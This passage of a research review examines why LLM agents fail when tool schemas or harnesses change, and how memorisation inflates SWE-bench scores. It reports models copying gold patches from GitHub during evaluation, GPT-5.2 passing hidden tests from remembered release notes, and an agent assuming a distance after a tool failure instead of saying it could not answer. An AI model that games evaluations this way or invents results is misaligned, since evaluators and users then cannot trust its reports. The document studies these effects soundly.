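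Agents can learn to depend on more than tool names. *ToolAnchor* (2026) reports that Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent trained for text research, used three new image tools less than two general-purpose models did on 100 questions. It averaged 24 web searches per question, against 7.5 and 5.1 for the others. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (May, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that act by writing Python code, where variables may or may not persist between steps. Agents fine-tuned on recorded runs partly learn to fit one of these arrangements, and renaming the tools would not reveal this. Other work, such as *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026), changes the structure of the tools, for example by splitting one lookup into a chain of three.

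### Many tools and few demonstrations

Training created a strong dependence in SciWorld but not in TextCraft. Gu and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how much an agent has to learn and how much data it has to learn from. SciWorld has 26 actions, and AgentGym's ALFWorld has 13. With so many to learn, it may be easier for a model to memorise which words follow which situations. SQLGym has one action and 3,000 training trajectories, which give a model plenty of opportunity to learn what the action is for.

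The two versions of WebShop fit this explanation. Both have two actions, but AgentLM was trained on 351 WebShop trajectories, while AgentGym supplies 3,930. The models trained on the larger set kept most of their gain, though they were also much newer, so the amount of data may not be the reason.

Other environments fit this pattern less well. TextCraft has three actions and 374 trajectories of eight rounds each, so it is very close to AgentBench's WebShop, which has two actions and 351 trajectories of about seven rounds. Yet renaming lowered the trained models' scores in TextCraft by about six points, and AgentLM's score in WebShop by 57. The weather environment has 19 actions and only 311 trajectories, so it should produce more dependence than SciWorld, but three of the four trained models had an IR slightly below 1 there, and there were almost no outdated calls.

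AgentBench's ALFWorld is another awkward case because it has the highest IR of any environment, though by its function count it should be easy to learn properly. Gu and colleagues count it as having two functions because they count the names that PIPE changes, and in ALFWorld PIPE changes only the two formatting labels.

The explanation is therefore a reasonable guess based on correlations between environments that differ in many other ways. A direct test would train the same model in the same environment several times, varying only the number of actions or trajectories.

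### Attempts to train the dependence away

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) noticed the problem before anyone measured it with PIPE. In *Agent-FLAN*, they observed that agent training data mixes two lessons, how to reason about a task and how to write in a fixed format. A model they trained on such data mostly learned the format. Its error on the formatted parts quickly fell to 0.04, while its error on the content stayed at 0.54.

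To fix this, they rewrote about 90% of the trajectories as ordinary conversation. A record that listed a thought, an action and the action's input became several turns of dialogue in which the user asks for each piece separately. They also added examples in which the agent should not call a tool, either because none is available or the user only wants to talk.

Trained this way, Llama 2 7B averaged 41.7 on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 38.2 for Chen and colleagues' reproduction of the AgentLM recipe. The improvement is useful, but it doesn't show whether the model still depended on the wording of its training environments.

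Fu, He and colleagues tested this in *AgentRefine* (January 2025), a year before PIPE. They trained Llama 3 8B on Agent-FLAN's data, which includes ALFWorld, and then slightly reworded ALFWorld's actions. They ran the same test on an untrained Llama 3 and on a model trained with their own method, AgentRefine, which uses no ALFWorld data. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Change to ALFWorld | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Agent-FLAN | AgentRefine |
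|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 67.2 | 44.8 |
| "with" becomes "using" in three actions | 23.1 | 21.6 | 50.0 |
| "go to" becomes "move to" | 24.6 | 51.4 | 51.5 |
| "take X from Y" becomes "from Y take X" | 17.9 | 27.6 | 54.5 |
| No space between an object's name and number | 17.9 | 52.2 | 45.5 |

On the original wording, Agent-FLAN leads AgentRefine by 22 points. Changing "with" to "using" in three actions puts it 28 points behind, and slightly below the untrained model. Averaged over the four changes, Agent-FLAN scores 38.2, so it still keeps some advantage over the untrained model's 20.9. (The average drop of about 30 points that Fu and colleagues report for Agent-FLAN also includes a fifth test, which isn't a change of wording.)

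In that fifth test, retraining Agent-FLAN without its ALFWorld examples reduced its success rate in ALFWorld from 67.2% to 1.5%. Only 672 of the 34,440 training examples came from ALFWorld, so almost all of the model's ability there came from 2% of its training data.

AgentRefine tries to teach a model to recover from mistakes. GPT-4o invents an environment with its own places, objects and actions, and then plays two roles, a game master who describes what happens and a player who tries to complete a task. The player makes errors, the game master points them out, and the player corrects them. The model learns from the whole record, but the training objective counts only the correct turns:

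J = average over trajectories of Σ (1 if turn i is correct, otherwise 0) × log π(thought and action in turn i | everything before it)

The model therefore sees the mistakes as context for the corrections, without learning to make them.

Learning to correct mistakes probably isn't why AgentRefine did well on the changed wording. In a smaller run with 8,000 training examples, Fu and colleagues removed the mistakes and corrections from the data. The average success rate over the original and reworded versions of ALFWorld was 48.8% without them and 48.5% with them, though the corrections did help on most of the unfamiliar tasks. For the changed wording, it may have mattered more that the model was trained on many invented environments and never on ALFWorld's usual phrases, so it had not learned to depend on them.

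Lv and colleagues took a more direct approach by altering 30% of the training trajectories. They renamed tools and reworded their documentation, inserted unexpected responses from the environment, and added tasks that the agent should refuse. After 800 training steps, this reduced the drop on the semantic trap from 50.4 points to 4.1. Renaming and rewording alone reduced it to 14.9, although the altered training data did not copy the kinds of change used in the test.

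## Do newer models and reinforcement learning remove the dependence on the interface?

Most of the agents that failed when researchers renamed their actions were small or old models trained by imitation. Some newer agents pass the same kind of test. In *EO-Gym*, the benchmark of satellite-data tasks, a model with 4 billion parameters was fine-tuned on 7,642 trajectories. After all its tools were renamed, it solved 66% of the tasks on its first attempt, compared with 65% under the old names. The prompt listed only the tools relevant to each task, which makes new names easier to handle, but a model that depended on the old names should still have lost points.

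Training helped less when a model had never practised with the tools it needed. The developers trained a separate model without any examples of one group of tools for fetching historical images. On tasks that needed those tools, training raised first-attempt success only from 5.7% to 10.9%, though this model had just 764 training examples.

Names are also only one part of an interface. A software company might combine ten tools into one, or require confirmation before every change, without altering what an agent can do. Liu, Tan and colleagues tested changes like these in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (September 2026). Schema bias is their term for differences in an agent's success across tool schemas that allow exactly the same actions.

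### Nine ways to rewrite a tool

One of their original tools, set_thermostat, takes a zone, a mode and a temperature. The table shows what each of the nine kinds of rewrite, which they call operators, does to it.

| Operator | What happens to the thermostat tool |
|---|---|
| Merge | It joins the 12 other climate tools in a single tool, and the agent names the operation it wants in an argument |
| Split | It becomes several tools, such as one for heating and one for cooling |
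| Nest arguments | The zone, mode and temperature go inside one "options" object |
| Rename | It becomes climate_set_thermostat, or a code such as fn_1748c5 |
| Strip descriptions | The explanation disappears, but the names and types stay |
| Reorder arguments | The temperature comes first |
| Transaction | The agent opens a transaction, sets each value in a separate call, and then commits |
| Reference resolution | The agent looks up a code for the zone and passes the code |
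| Schema discovery | The prompt leaves the tool out, and the agent has to request a list of climate tools |

To check that a rewritten schema is equivalent, Liu and colleagues translate calls back into the original actions. Each task has a known correct sequence of original actions, a*. Their software writes out the calls that would produce this sequence under the new schema, runs them, and decodes the result. The schema passes only if

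decoded actions = a*

For example, the five calls of a thermostat transaction must decode to one set_thermostat action with the right zone, mode and temperature. About 50,000 of these checks found three programming errors before the tests began and none afterwards.

This shows that a correct sequence of calls exists and has the same effect, but not that the sequence is equally easy to find.

The main experiment used 12 invented domains, such as heating, laundry and calendars, with 168 operations and 2,748 requests. A request takes between one and six original actions, and the agent succeeds only if it carries out exactly those actions. If it makes a call that the schema doesn't allow, it gets an error message and can try again. Nine open models attempted every request under 32 schemas, the original and 31 rewrites. Two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, attempted them under 13 schemas.

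### What the rewrites cost

Changes to the surface of a single tool did little harm. Replacing the names with meaningless codes changed the scores of eight of the nine open models by at most three points, though the smallest Qwen2.5 model's score fell from 54% to 27%. The descriptions remained, so a model could still read what each tool did. Nesting the arguments, reordering them or removing the descriptions changed every open model's score by at most four points.

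Splitting tools also cost little, but merging all of a domain's tools into one lowered success by a median of 19 points. The size of the loss depended heavily on the model and on how the merged tool took its arguments. In the flat form, each argument carries the name of its operation. The nested form puts the arguments of all the operations into one shared object, while the union form gives each operation an object of its own. These are approximate success rates in per cent:

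| Model | Original tools | Merged, flat | Merged, nested | Merged, union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 79 | 0 | 24 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76 | 75 | 43 | 54 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84 | 83 | 20 | 82 |

Gemma completed nothing with the flat schema and almost as much as usual with the union schema. Depending on which schema a benchmark used, an evaluator would have reported that Gemma can't use tools or that it is about as good as its rivals.

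Many of the older models did much worse when one action was spread over several calls. Qwen3-4B succeeded on 77% of requests with the original tools, 28% with transactions and 7% with schema discovery. The newest open models, from the Qwen3.5 family, scored between 75% and 84% on these protocols. Models that could follow the procedure had no trouble looking up a code first, and some did better this way than with the original tools.

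Newer models cope with more interfaces, but their success still depends on which one they are given. Equivalent schemas changed the success rates of both closed models by 32 points. Both did poorly on schemas that showed all 168 operations at once, whereas the original schema shows only those for the relevant domain. These schemas therefore changed the size of the catalogue as well as the interface. Liu and colleagues separated the two effects on Qwen3-4B by showing the full catalogue with its original names, and found that the larger catalogue explained nearly all of the loss.

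### The same rewrites on public benchmarks

Liu and colleagues then rewrote the tools of four existing benchmarks: τ²-bench; BFCL, which tests function calling; AutomationBench, which uses office automation tools; and MCP-Atlas, which uses tools that connect through a common protocol. The table gives Qwen3.5-27B's original scores out of 100 and the change in points under some of the rewrites.

| Schema | τ²-bench airline | τ²-bench retail | BFCL | AutomationBench | MCP-Atlas |
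|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 78 | 47 | 73 | 53 | 54 |
| All tools merged | −16 | −30 | −67 | −44 | −26 |
| One merged tool per class | −2 | −10 | −41 | −29 | −40 |
| No descriptions | +2 | +5 | −23 | −11 | −7 |
| Arguments reordered | −6 | −5 | −1 | −1 | −5 |
| Transaction | −10 | −10 | −3 | −4 | +1 |
| Schema discovery | −8 | −1 | +2 | −5 | −9 |

Merging was again the most damaging change, and it hurt this model much more than it had in the invented domains. This may be partly because the software dropped invalid calls without an error message or a second try, which is harsher than most real systems. The airline results are also imprecise, with a standard error of six or seven points on 50 tasks. In both τ²-bench domains, the model under test also played the customer.

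The 23-point loss on BFCL without tool descriptions is hard to call bias. BFCL's tools rely on their descriptions, so without them the agent had equivalent actions but less information about what the tools did.

### Unfamiliar, or just harder?

As with renamed actions, an agent may fail on an equivalent schema out of habit or because the new schema is harder to use. The experiments contain evidence of both.

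The best evidence of habit comes from Liu and colleagues, who repeated the tests but accepted a call in the wrong form if it decoded to a valid original action. Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on the flat merged schema rose 69 points, from 7% to roughly its usual level. The model had been choosing the right actions but calling them by their individual names instead of through the merged tool. Forcing only its first call to follow the schema raised its score to 74%. That restriction adds no information about the tools, so it is hard to see why it would help a model that found them confusing.

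Adding one sentence about how to call the tools raised Qwen3-4B's score from 36% to 64% on the flat merged schema and from 7% to 52% on schema discovery. This also fits the habit explanation, although clearer instructions would also help an agent that found the schema hard to understand.

The habit is probably a general expectation, learned from many examples of tool use, that each function has its own tool. It can't be memory of this test, because Liu and colleagues wrote the domains themselves.

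The newest models, Qwen3.5, show almost no sign of losing points because they make calls in the wrong form. Accepting such calls never raised their scores by more than two points, but the nested merge lowered them by about 60 points. The nested schema is probably harder to use, because in the published example the shared object doesn't mark which operation each argument belongs to, whereas the flat form labels every argument.

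Other results also point to difficulty. Liu and colleagues distributed all 168 functions among twelve merged tools with neutral names, once by subject and once at random. Llama-3.1-8B scored 60% with the sensible groups and 14% with the random ones. The number of tools and their sizes were the same, but a function is easier to find among related functions. (Sensible groups are also more like ordinary software, so familiarity may have helped a little.)

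Protocols with several steps give an agent more chances to fail. A thermostat transaction takes five calls, so a request with three such actions takes 15 calls instead of three. If each call had an independent 98% chance of success, an agent that had memorised nothing would complete 94% of these requests with the original tools but only 74% with transactions. Qwen3-4B followed the transaction protocol in 97% of short tests with a single instruction, but succeeded on only 28% of the full requests. In a separate test modelled on τ²-bench failures, replacing one combined lookup with a chain of three lowered the same model's success rate by 86 percentage points.

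A loss on an equivalent schema can therefore reflect memorisation or difficulty. Most of the older models' loss on merged tools looks like habit, but difficulty seems the better explanation for the newest models and for long protocols. An evaluator who wants a firmer answer has to build a comparison that separates the two.

### Training on one schema or several

If habit comes from seeing one interface in training, training on several should weaken it. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 requests from eight of the domains, using either imitation or reinforcement learning. For each method, they trained one version on only the original schema and another on a mixture of seven schemas. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

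| Schema at test | Untrained | Imitation, original only | Imitation, mixture | Reinforcement, original only | Reinforcement, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77 | 79 | 69 | 82 | 81 |
| All tools merged (flat) | 36 | 47 | 70 | 47 | 79 |
| Transaction | 28 | 18 | 51 | 30 | 62 |
| Schema discovery | 7 | 2 | 74 | 13 | 75 |

Reinforcement learning on the original schema alone improved scores on the hard variants only a little, so the model evidently needed something other than more practice at the tasks. Reinforcement learning on the mixture produced large gains on all three variants and maintained the score on the original schema. Imitation on the mixture also restored performance on these variants but lowered the score on the original schema by eight points. The size of that drop is uncertain because individual runs on the original schema scored anywhere from 42% to 84%.

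The gains mostly did not extend to new kinds of rewrite. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the model by imitation on seven rewrites. Success rose by 14.6 points on those rewrites and by 8.8 on new combinations of them, but fell by 2.4 on new kinds of rewrite. On the four public benchmarks, reinforcement learning with the mixture added an average of three points on the rewrites in the mixture and 0.3 on the rest.

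Supplementary runs by Liu and colleagues suggest that training on one schema can improve performance on others. Their conclusion that training repairs a schema only when that schema is in the training data therefore seems slightly too strong. A model trained by imitation on transactions alone rose from 37% to 75% on merged tools and from 7% to 35% on schema discovery, neither of which it had practised. Reinforcement learning on transactions alone raised schema discovery to 49% in one run, but only to 8% when the environment silently carried out invalid calls instead of rejecting them. Perhaps the model learned from rejections to check what the schema allowed, which would be useful with any interface. These results are promising but tentative, because each condition had only one or two runs.

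### Does reinforcement learning generalise better than imitation?

Many researchers believe that reinforcement learning (RL) removes this dependence. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) traces the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" to a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, or training by imitation. Lv and colleagues, whose semantic trap showed imitation-trained agents choosing tools by name, compared the two methods for tool use. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with each method, then changed the environment in many ways. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the end of training. For changes that affect a single tool, it shows the results for the tool that looks up adult ticket prices.

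| Change | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Tool gets a synonym as its name | 30.0 | 78.5 | 87.7 |
| Tool gets a random name | 21.6 | 66.8 | 79.2 |
| Description forbids the tool's old use (semantic trap) | 20.6 | 40.8 | 64.3 |
| Tool fails and the error names a replacement | 23.2 | 48.9 | 88.5 |
| Tool returns nothing | 18.1 | 45.8 | 50.0 |
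| Price discount rule changes | 28.0 | 68.9 | 92.3 |
| Request contains a lot of irrelevant text | 14.0 | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| Tools depend on one another in reverse | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Same kind of task in a medical setting | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |

The model trained by reinforcement learning usually lost less accuracy than the imitation-trained model, and the difference was largest when the environment's response specified the next step. When an error message named a replacement tool, the reinforcement-learning model switched to it and kept nearly all of its accuracy, while the imitation-trained model often continued as if the first call had worked. Lv and colleagues found similar patterns after they replaced the simulated distance tool with a live mapping service and retrained both models.

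Irrelevant text is an exception that the slogan would not predict. It cost the reinforcement-trained model 30 points and the imitation-trained one only seven.

Both models did badly when the tools' dependencies changed direction. In training, the agent used a place's name to get its coordinates, the coordinates to get its phone number, and the phone number to get a name. The test reversed these links and documented the new order. Each trained model kept about 48% of its normal accuracy, and both often acted as though the old order still applied. Even so, they got about twice as many answers right as the untrained model. The imitation result is unstable, since the same training run had scored only 15.1% on this test 200 steps earlier.

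Several of these changes alter what the task means. If a description forbids a tool's old use, or a discount changes from 0.5 to 0.1 of the price, the previously correct action becomes wrong. These tests show whether an agent reads its current instructions, but they don't measure schema bias, which is about different ways of expressing the same action.

The untrained model had not practised with these tools, yet it lost 29.8% of its normal accuracy on the semantic trap, compared with 29.6% for the reinforcement-trained model. Some of the loss must therefore come from the trap being a harder test, for example because two tools now have similar names. Lv and colleagues report all losses on this test as shares of each model's own normal accuracy. In percentage points, the untrained model lost fewer than nine.

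The agents' tool calls are clearer evidence of memorisation than their accuracy. The imitation-trained model called the forbidden tool about five times as often as the reinforcement-trained one, and almost 15 times as often as the untrained one. Difficulty alone would not explain why it made that particular mistake so often.

Neither imitation nor reinforcement training taught the agent when to give up. When a necessary tool failed and had no replacement, the untrained model refused to answer 12.2% of the time and the imitation-trained model 0.2%. The reinforcement-trained model often identified the failure but answered anyway. In one case, it wrote that the distance tool was unavailable and then assumed a distance of 10,000 metres. Its training used only questions that had a correct answer and rewarded the model for giving it.

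### The method or the data?

Much of reinforcement learning's advantage here may come from what the models saw in training rather than from the method itself. Lv and colleagues' demonstrations for imitation contained only successful calls, while a model that learns by trial and error encounters many failures. When they added unexpected feedback to the demonstrations, the imitation-trained model's loss on their feedback test fell from 45.3% to 3.2%.

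Other comparisons support this. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of imitation's apparent failure to training on fixed instruction templates. With varied prompts and written-out reasoning in the demonstrations, imitation matched or beat reinforcement learning on their benchmarks. Reinforcement learning also usually uses many more attempts at each problem. When Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave both methods the same total number of attempts in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, imitation generalised as well as reinforcement learning, and better with a carefully mixed set of demonstrations.

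Liu and colleagues found that the wording of requests in the training data had a large effect on its own. Qwen3-4B averaged 44.7% over ten schemas in unfamiliar domains after imitation on 500 demonstrations with formulaic requests, and 68.0% when the same demonstrations had conversational requests. They also found that the better training method can depend on the test. Imitation beat reinforcement learning by 39.6 points on airline tasks from the generator that had produced the training data, but trailed it by 9.7 points on τ²-bench's airline tasks.

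### Varying the whole harness

Developers of commercial agents have met the same problem on a larger scale. *Aligning to What?* (2025), by a member of MiniMax's M2 team, describes how the team first tried to make the model generalise by adding more tools. Benchmark scores rose, but the model performed much worse in a different harness. The team concluded that training had to vary everything around the model, including the system prompt and the tool descriptions.

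This approach has since spread. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) says that training on more tool-call formats consistently made the model handle format variation better. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in several harnesses, with different call formats and different ways of shortening the history. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports robust performance in eight harness configurations and says this is consistent with its varied training data. Unlike Liu and colleagues' experiment, these reports don't isolate the effect of variety, since a stronger model might be more robust for other reasons.

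In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) ran open coding models in four harnesses and got a less encouraging result. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks that three of the models solved.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before fine-tuning | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego, trained in OpenHands | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
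| Nex-N1, trained on many formats | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |

Training on many formats worked well for Claude Code, but scores still dropped sharply in the other two harnesses. SWE-Lego's collapse in OpenCode was clearly an interface failure, because OpenCode couldn't parse most of its tool calls.

Thangarajah and colleagues argue that fine-tuning causes the divergence, since the untrained models' scores cover a narrower range. The range is narrower in absolute points, but the untrained Qwen3-32B scored 72% lower in mini-swe-agent than in OpenHands, a larger proportional drop than either fine-tuned model showed. Mini-swe-agent gives the model only a command line and no structured tools, so it may be harder for any model of this size. Nex-N1 still beat the model it started from in both of the less favourable harnesses, so much of what it had learned about fixing code carried over.

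Equal scores in two harnesses don't prove that a model is robust to the choice of harness. *GameASG-Bench* (2026), a test of building small games, ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Claude Code and in OpenAI's Codex. The model completed 18 of the 47 tasks in each harness, but only ten tasks were completed in both. Some of that disagreement is probably chance, and repeated runs in a single harness would show how much.

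## How much of a coding agent's score is memory of the test repositories?

SWE-bench Verified, the best-known coding benchmark, takes its tasks from popular Python projects on GitHub, and developers train language models on code from the same site. An agent that scores 80% may therefore have been trained on the code it is tested on, including many of the answers.

### How a bug report becomes a task

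Each task starts from an issue, a public post that reports a bug or asks for a feature. A developer later resolved the issue by changing the code and adding or updating tests. The benchmark contains 2,294 such cases from 12 projects, including the web framework Django.

The agent receives the issue text and a copy of the project's repository from just before a human developer fixed the issue. It writes its own change, called a patch. The grader runs two sets of tests that the agent never sees. One set failed on the old code and passed after the developer's fix. The other set passed both before and after, so a failure there means the agent has broken something else. The agent's patch has to pass every test in both sets. Evaluators call the developer's fix the gold patch, but the agent's patch doesn't have to resemble it.

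SWE-bench appeared in 2023. OpenAI later had engineers review 1,699 of its tasks, three to a task. It kept 500 that seemed clear and fairly tested, and released them as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

The test repositories are public. Once developers accept a fix, it usually stays in the project, so anyone who copies the project later also copies the answer. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *BenchChecker* that more than 85% of the projects behind six bug-fixing benchmarks appear in The Stack v2, the largest public collection of training code. Most of the fixes in SWE-bench Verified date from before 2023, while the training data of nearly all recent models runs into 2024 or later.

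Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a set-up in which agents can't look up the fix during the test, because they have no network access and the repository history ends at the time of the issue. These restrictions can't remove what a model learned in training.

### Naming the file without seeing the code

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) ran an early test for memory of the test repositories in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*. They gave models a project's name and the text of an issue, but none of the code, and asked which file needed to change. A model that had never seen the project would have to guess the path. OpenAI's o3 gave a correct path for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

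The researchers then asked the same question about tasks from the rest of SWE-bench, newer issues from the same 12 projects, and tasks from seven other popular Python projects, such as NumPy and PyTorch. The table gives the percentage of correct paths for three of the ten models.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Rest of SWE-bench | Newer issues, same projects | Other popular projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
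| o3 | 76 | 69 | 59 | 55 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 73 | 71 | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63 | 57 | 43 | 47 |

(These figures come from the paper's chart. Its text gives slightly different ranges, with a maximum of 53% for the other projects.)

Some issues mention the file, so the researchers removed those that contained file paths or import statements. After this, o3 still got 70% right on Verified, compared with 50% on the newer issues.

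Liang and colleagues see two kinds of memory, one of particular tasks and one of the 12 projects. The evidence is better for memory of particular tasks. Most of the drop occurs between old and new issues in the same projects, and moving to other projects makes little further difference. If familiarity with the 12 projects were the main advantage, it should have helped with their newer issues too. The small gap between Verified and the rest of SWE-bench is weak evidence of either kind of memory, because OpenAI's reviewers chose the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions, which make the file easier to guess.

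In another test, the researchers deleted the functions that the gold patch had changed and asked models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. They then measured how many five-token sequences in the answer also appeared in the corrected function. For Claude 4 Opus, the overlap was 34.9% on Verified, 18.2% on newer issues and 13.9% on other projects. For o3-mini, it was only 3.6% on Verified, though o3-mini had named the right file 68% of the time. This suggests that a model can be familiar with a project's structure without being able to reproduce its code.

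Finally, models saw only the lines of code just before each change and had to write what came next. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed block exactly in 31.6% of the tasks, and o3-mini in 11.7%. This result is harder to interpret because a block can be a single predictable line, and Liang and colleagues didn't run the test on newer tasks for comparison.

These tests show that the models had seen much of the material. None of them required a model to fix a bug in the usual way, so they don't show how far memory raised the models' scores.

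### A parameter that the task never asks for

By February 2026 the highest score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, only six points higher than half a year earlier. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the tasks. It had at least six engineers examine each of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

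In most of the faulty tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One task's tests import a function called get_annotation, which the issue never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails. In other faulty tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue didn't describe. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests cover three.

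OpenAI had picked hard tasks, so the 59.4% fault rate is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty tasks alone are 16% of the benchmark's 500, well above the 5–10% error rate Epoch AI had estimated. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Faults like these make memory more useful. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them suggests how. The hidden tests for that task, which comes from Django, use a new parameter called edit_only that the issue text doesn't explicitly ask for. A good solution that gave the parameter another sensible name would fail the tests.

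GPT-5.2 wrote that Django's edit_only parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". It noted that the repository was a development version of 4.1, reasoned that the code might predate the parameter, and decided to add it. The parameter did not exist in the repository yet, so the model can't have found this information there. It evidently remembered Django's later release notes.

This is unusually direct evidence that memory helped an agent pass. Knowing Django's release notes is useful in ordinary work, but it could not help in this way on a new issue, because nobody has yet written the fix or the notes that describe it. The case also shows that the effects of memory and bad tests are hard to separate. An equally skilled model that had never seen the release notes might have failed because of the bad tests, so the gap between the two models' scores would partly measure test quality.

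OpenAI then tested for memorisation more systematically by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the answers and up to 15 turns per task to elicit details from each model. A second model judged how much the replies revealed, and another check excluded cases in which GPT-5 had disclosed too much. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task text for some tasks. Gemini reproduced one Django fix, including its line numbers, from the task's identifier alone.

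OpenAI published examples without a count, so the probe shows that every model had seen some of the benchmark but not how much.

### Remembering a fix and needing it

One of OpenAI's examples also shows that a model can recall part of a patch and still get the fix wrong. The issue asked Django not to query the database when a login has no username. Given a fragment of that request, GPT-5.2 recalled the condition in the gold patch, including a check for a missing password that the fragment doesn't mention. But it put the condition before the step where Django looks for the username under a custom name, such as an email field, when the gold patch puts it after. With GPT-5.2's version, Django would turn away users who log in that way.

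Even perfect recall doesn't show that a score depended on it, because the agent may have been able to solve the task anyway. Suppose an agent can solve 70 of 100 tasks by skill and remembers the fixes for 60. If all 60 are among the tasks it can already solve, memory adds nothing to its score. If memory covers all 30 of the tasks it can't solve, it adds 30 points. If skill and memory are independent, it adds

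(1 − 0.70) × 0.60 = 0.18

or 18 points. A recall probe measures the 60, but the effect on the score could be anything from 0 to 30.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), who maintain a successor to SWE-bench, report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that in one of their runs with the network open, a frontier model copied the original solution from GitHub word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. After they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those tasks. It therefore didn't need to copy about two-thirds of the 351 solutions, unless it was relying on memory instead once GitHub was blocked.

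Agents also fail tasks whose answers they have probably seen. Wu and colleagues examined 30 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the ten best submissions consistently failed. In 16 of them, the most common problem was that the agent looked for the bug in the wrong part of the code, where remembering the fix would not help.

Some developers check for memorisation by comparing an agent's patch with the gold patch. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks beyond bug fixing, reports that its agents' patches overlap too little with the gold patches to have been recited from memory. Wu and colleagues explain that this kind of check can err in both directions. A model may write a patch close to the gold patch because the issue makes the fix obvious, or it may remember the idea of the fix and express it in different code.

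Anthropic also screens these benchmarks for memorisation. In a footnote quoted in the blog post *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, it says that Claude Opus 4.7 keeps its lead over Opus 4.6 when the flagged problems are excluded. This is some evidence that the improvement was real, but memory could still account for part of both models' scores.

### Comparing seen and unseen fixes

Wu and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of memorisation on scores by removing the tasks whose fixes a model had probably seen. They first test whether the model trained on a project by showing it the beginnings of distinctive snippets and counting how often it completes them exactly. Every commercial model they tested completed enough snippets to pass this test for every project. They then treat the model as having seen a fix if that fix was still in the project at the model's training cutoff. On open models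 with known training data, the method separated seen from unseen tasks well.

For the ten best submissions as of October 2025, removing the seen tasks lowered the success rate by between 5.2% and 11.8% of its original value. The best submission, an agent called TRAE, fell from 78.8% to 74.7%. These are its results, grouped by how long a human would need for the task:

| Time for a human | All tasks | Fix probably unseen |
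|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 169 of 194 (87%) | 48 of 57 (84%) |
| 15–60 minutes | 205 of 261 (79%) | 73 of 91 (80%) |
| 1–4 hours | 19 of 42 (45%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |
| Over 4 hours | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 394 of 500 (78.8%) | 130 of 174 (74.7%) |

Much of TRAE's drop comes from a change in the mix of tasks. Tasks of one to four hours make up 8% of the full benchmark but 14% of the unseen tasks. With the original mix and the success rates in the right-hand column, TRAE would score 77.6%, a loss of 1.2 points, well within the noise for 174 tasks. The same adjustment reduces the largest drop among the ten, from the OpenHands agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, from 8.3 points to 5.3.

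All ten submissions lost at least a fifth of their success rate on tasks of one to four hours, and Wu and colleagues conclude from this that models rely more on memory as tasks get harder. The conclusion may be right, but it is based on at most 25 unseen tasks, nearly the same ones for every submission.

The overall loss shrank from 42.5% for a 2023 model to 5.2% for a 2025 model. This fits the idea that newer models need memory less, since a model that can solve most tasks has little to gain from it. But the losses are relative, so a model that solved very few tasks could show a large loss because of just a handful of tasks.

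Most of the tasks treated as unseen are old tasks whose fixes developers later removed or rewrote, so a model's training data could include the original fixes from older copies of the projects. If so, the comparison would underestimate the effect of memory.

### The same bug in a disguised repository

Another approach is to keep the task and change how the code looks. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, rewrote the tasks of SWE-bench Verified at four levels:

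1. A language model rephrases the issue, and a second model checks that no requirement has been lost.
2. Software replaces the project's own names for files, classes and functions. Django's QuerySet, for example, might become LedgerSuite. The software translates the agent's commands back into the original names before running them, much as PIPE does for renamed tools.
3. The functions and classes within a file appear in a different order, as far as the code allows.
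4. A language model rewrites the code around the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same, bug included.

To check the third and fourth levels, the researchers ran the project's tests on each rewritten version V. They kept it only if

every test that passed before still passes on V, and the tests for the bug still fail on V

The first condition catches rewrites that break something, and the second catches rewrites that accidentally fix the bug. Reviewers also inspected 100 random tasks at each level and confirmed that the task and the information needed to solve it stayed the same.

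Each model attempted three rewritten versions of every task, and the scores after rewriting are averages over the three versions. The table gives the percentage solved by each of the three models that attempted all 500 tasks.

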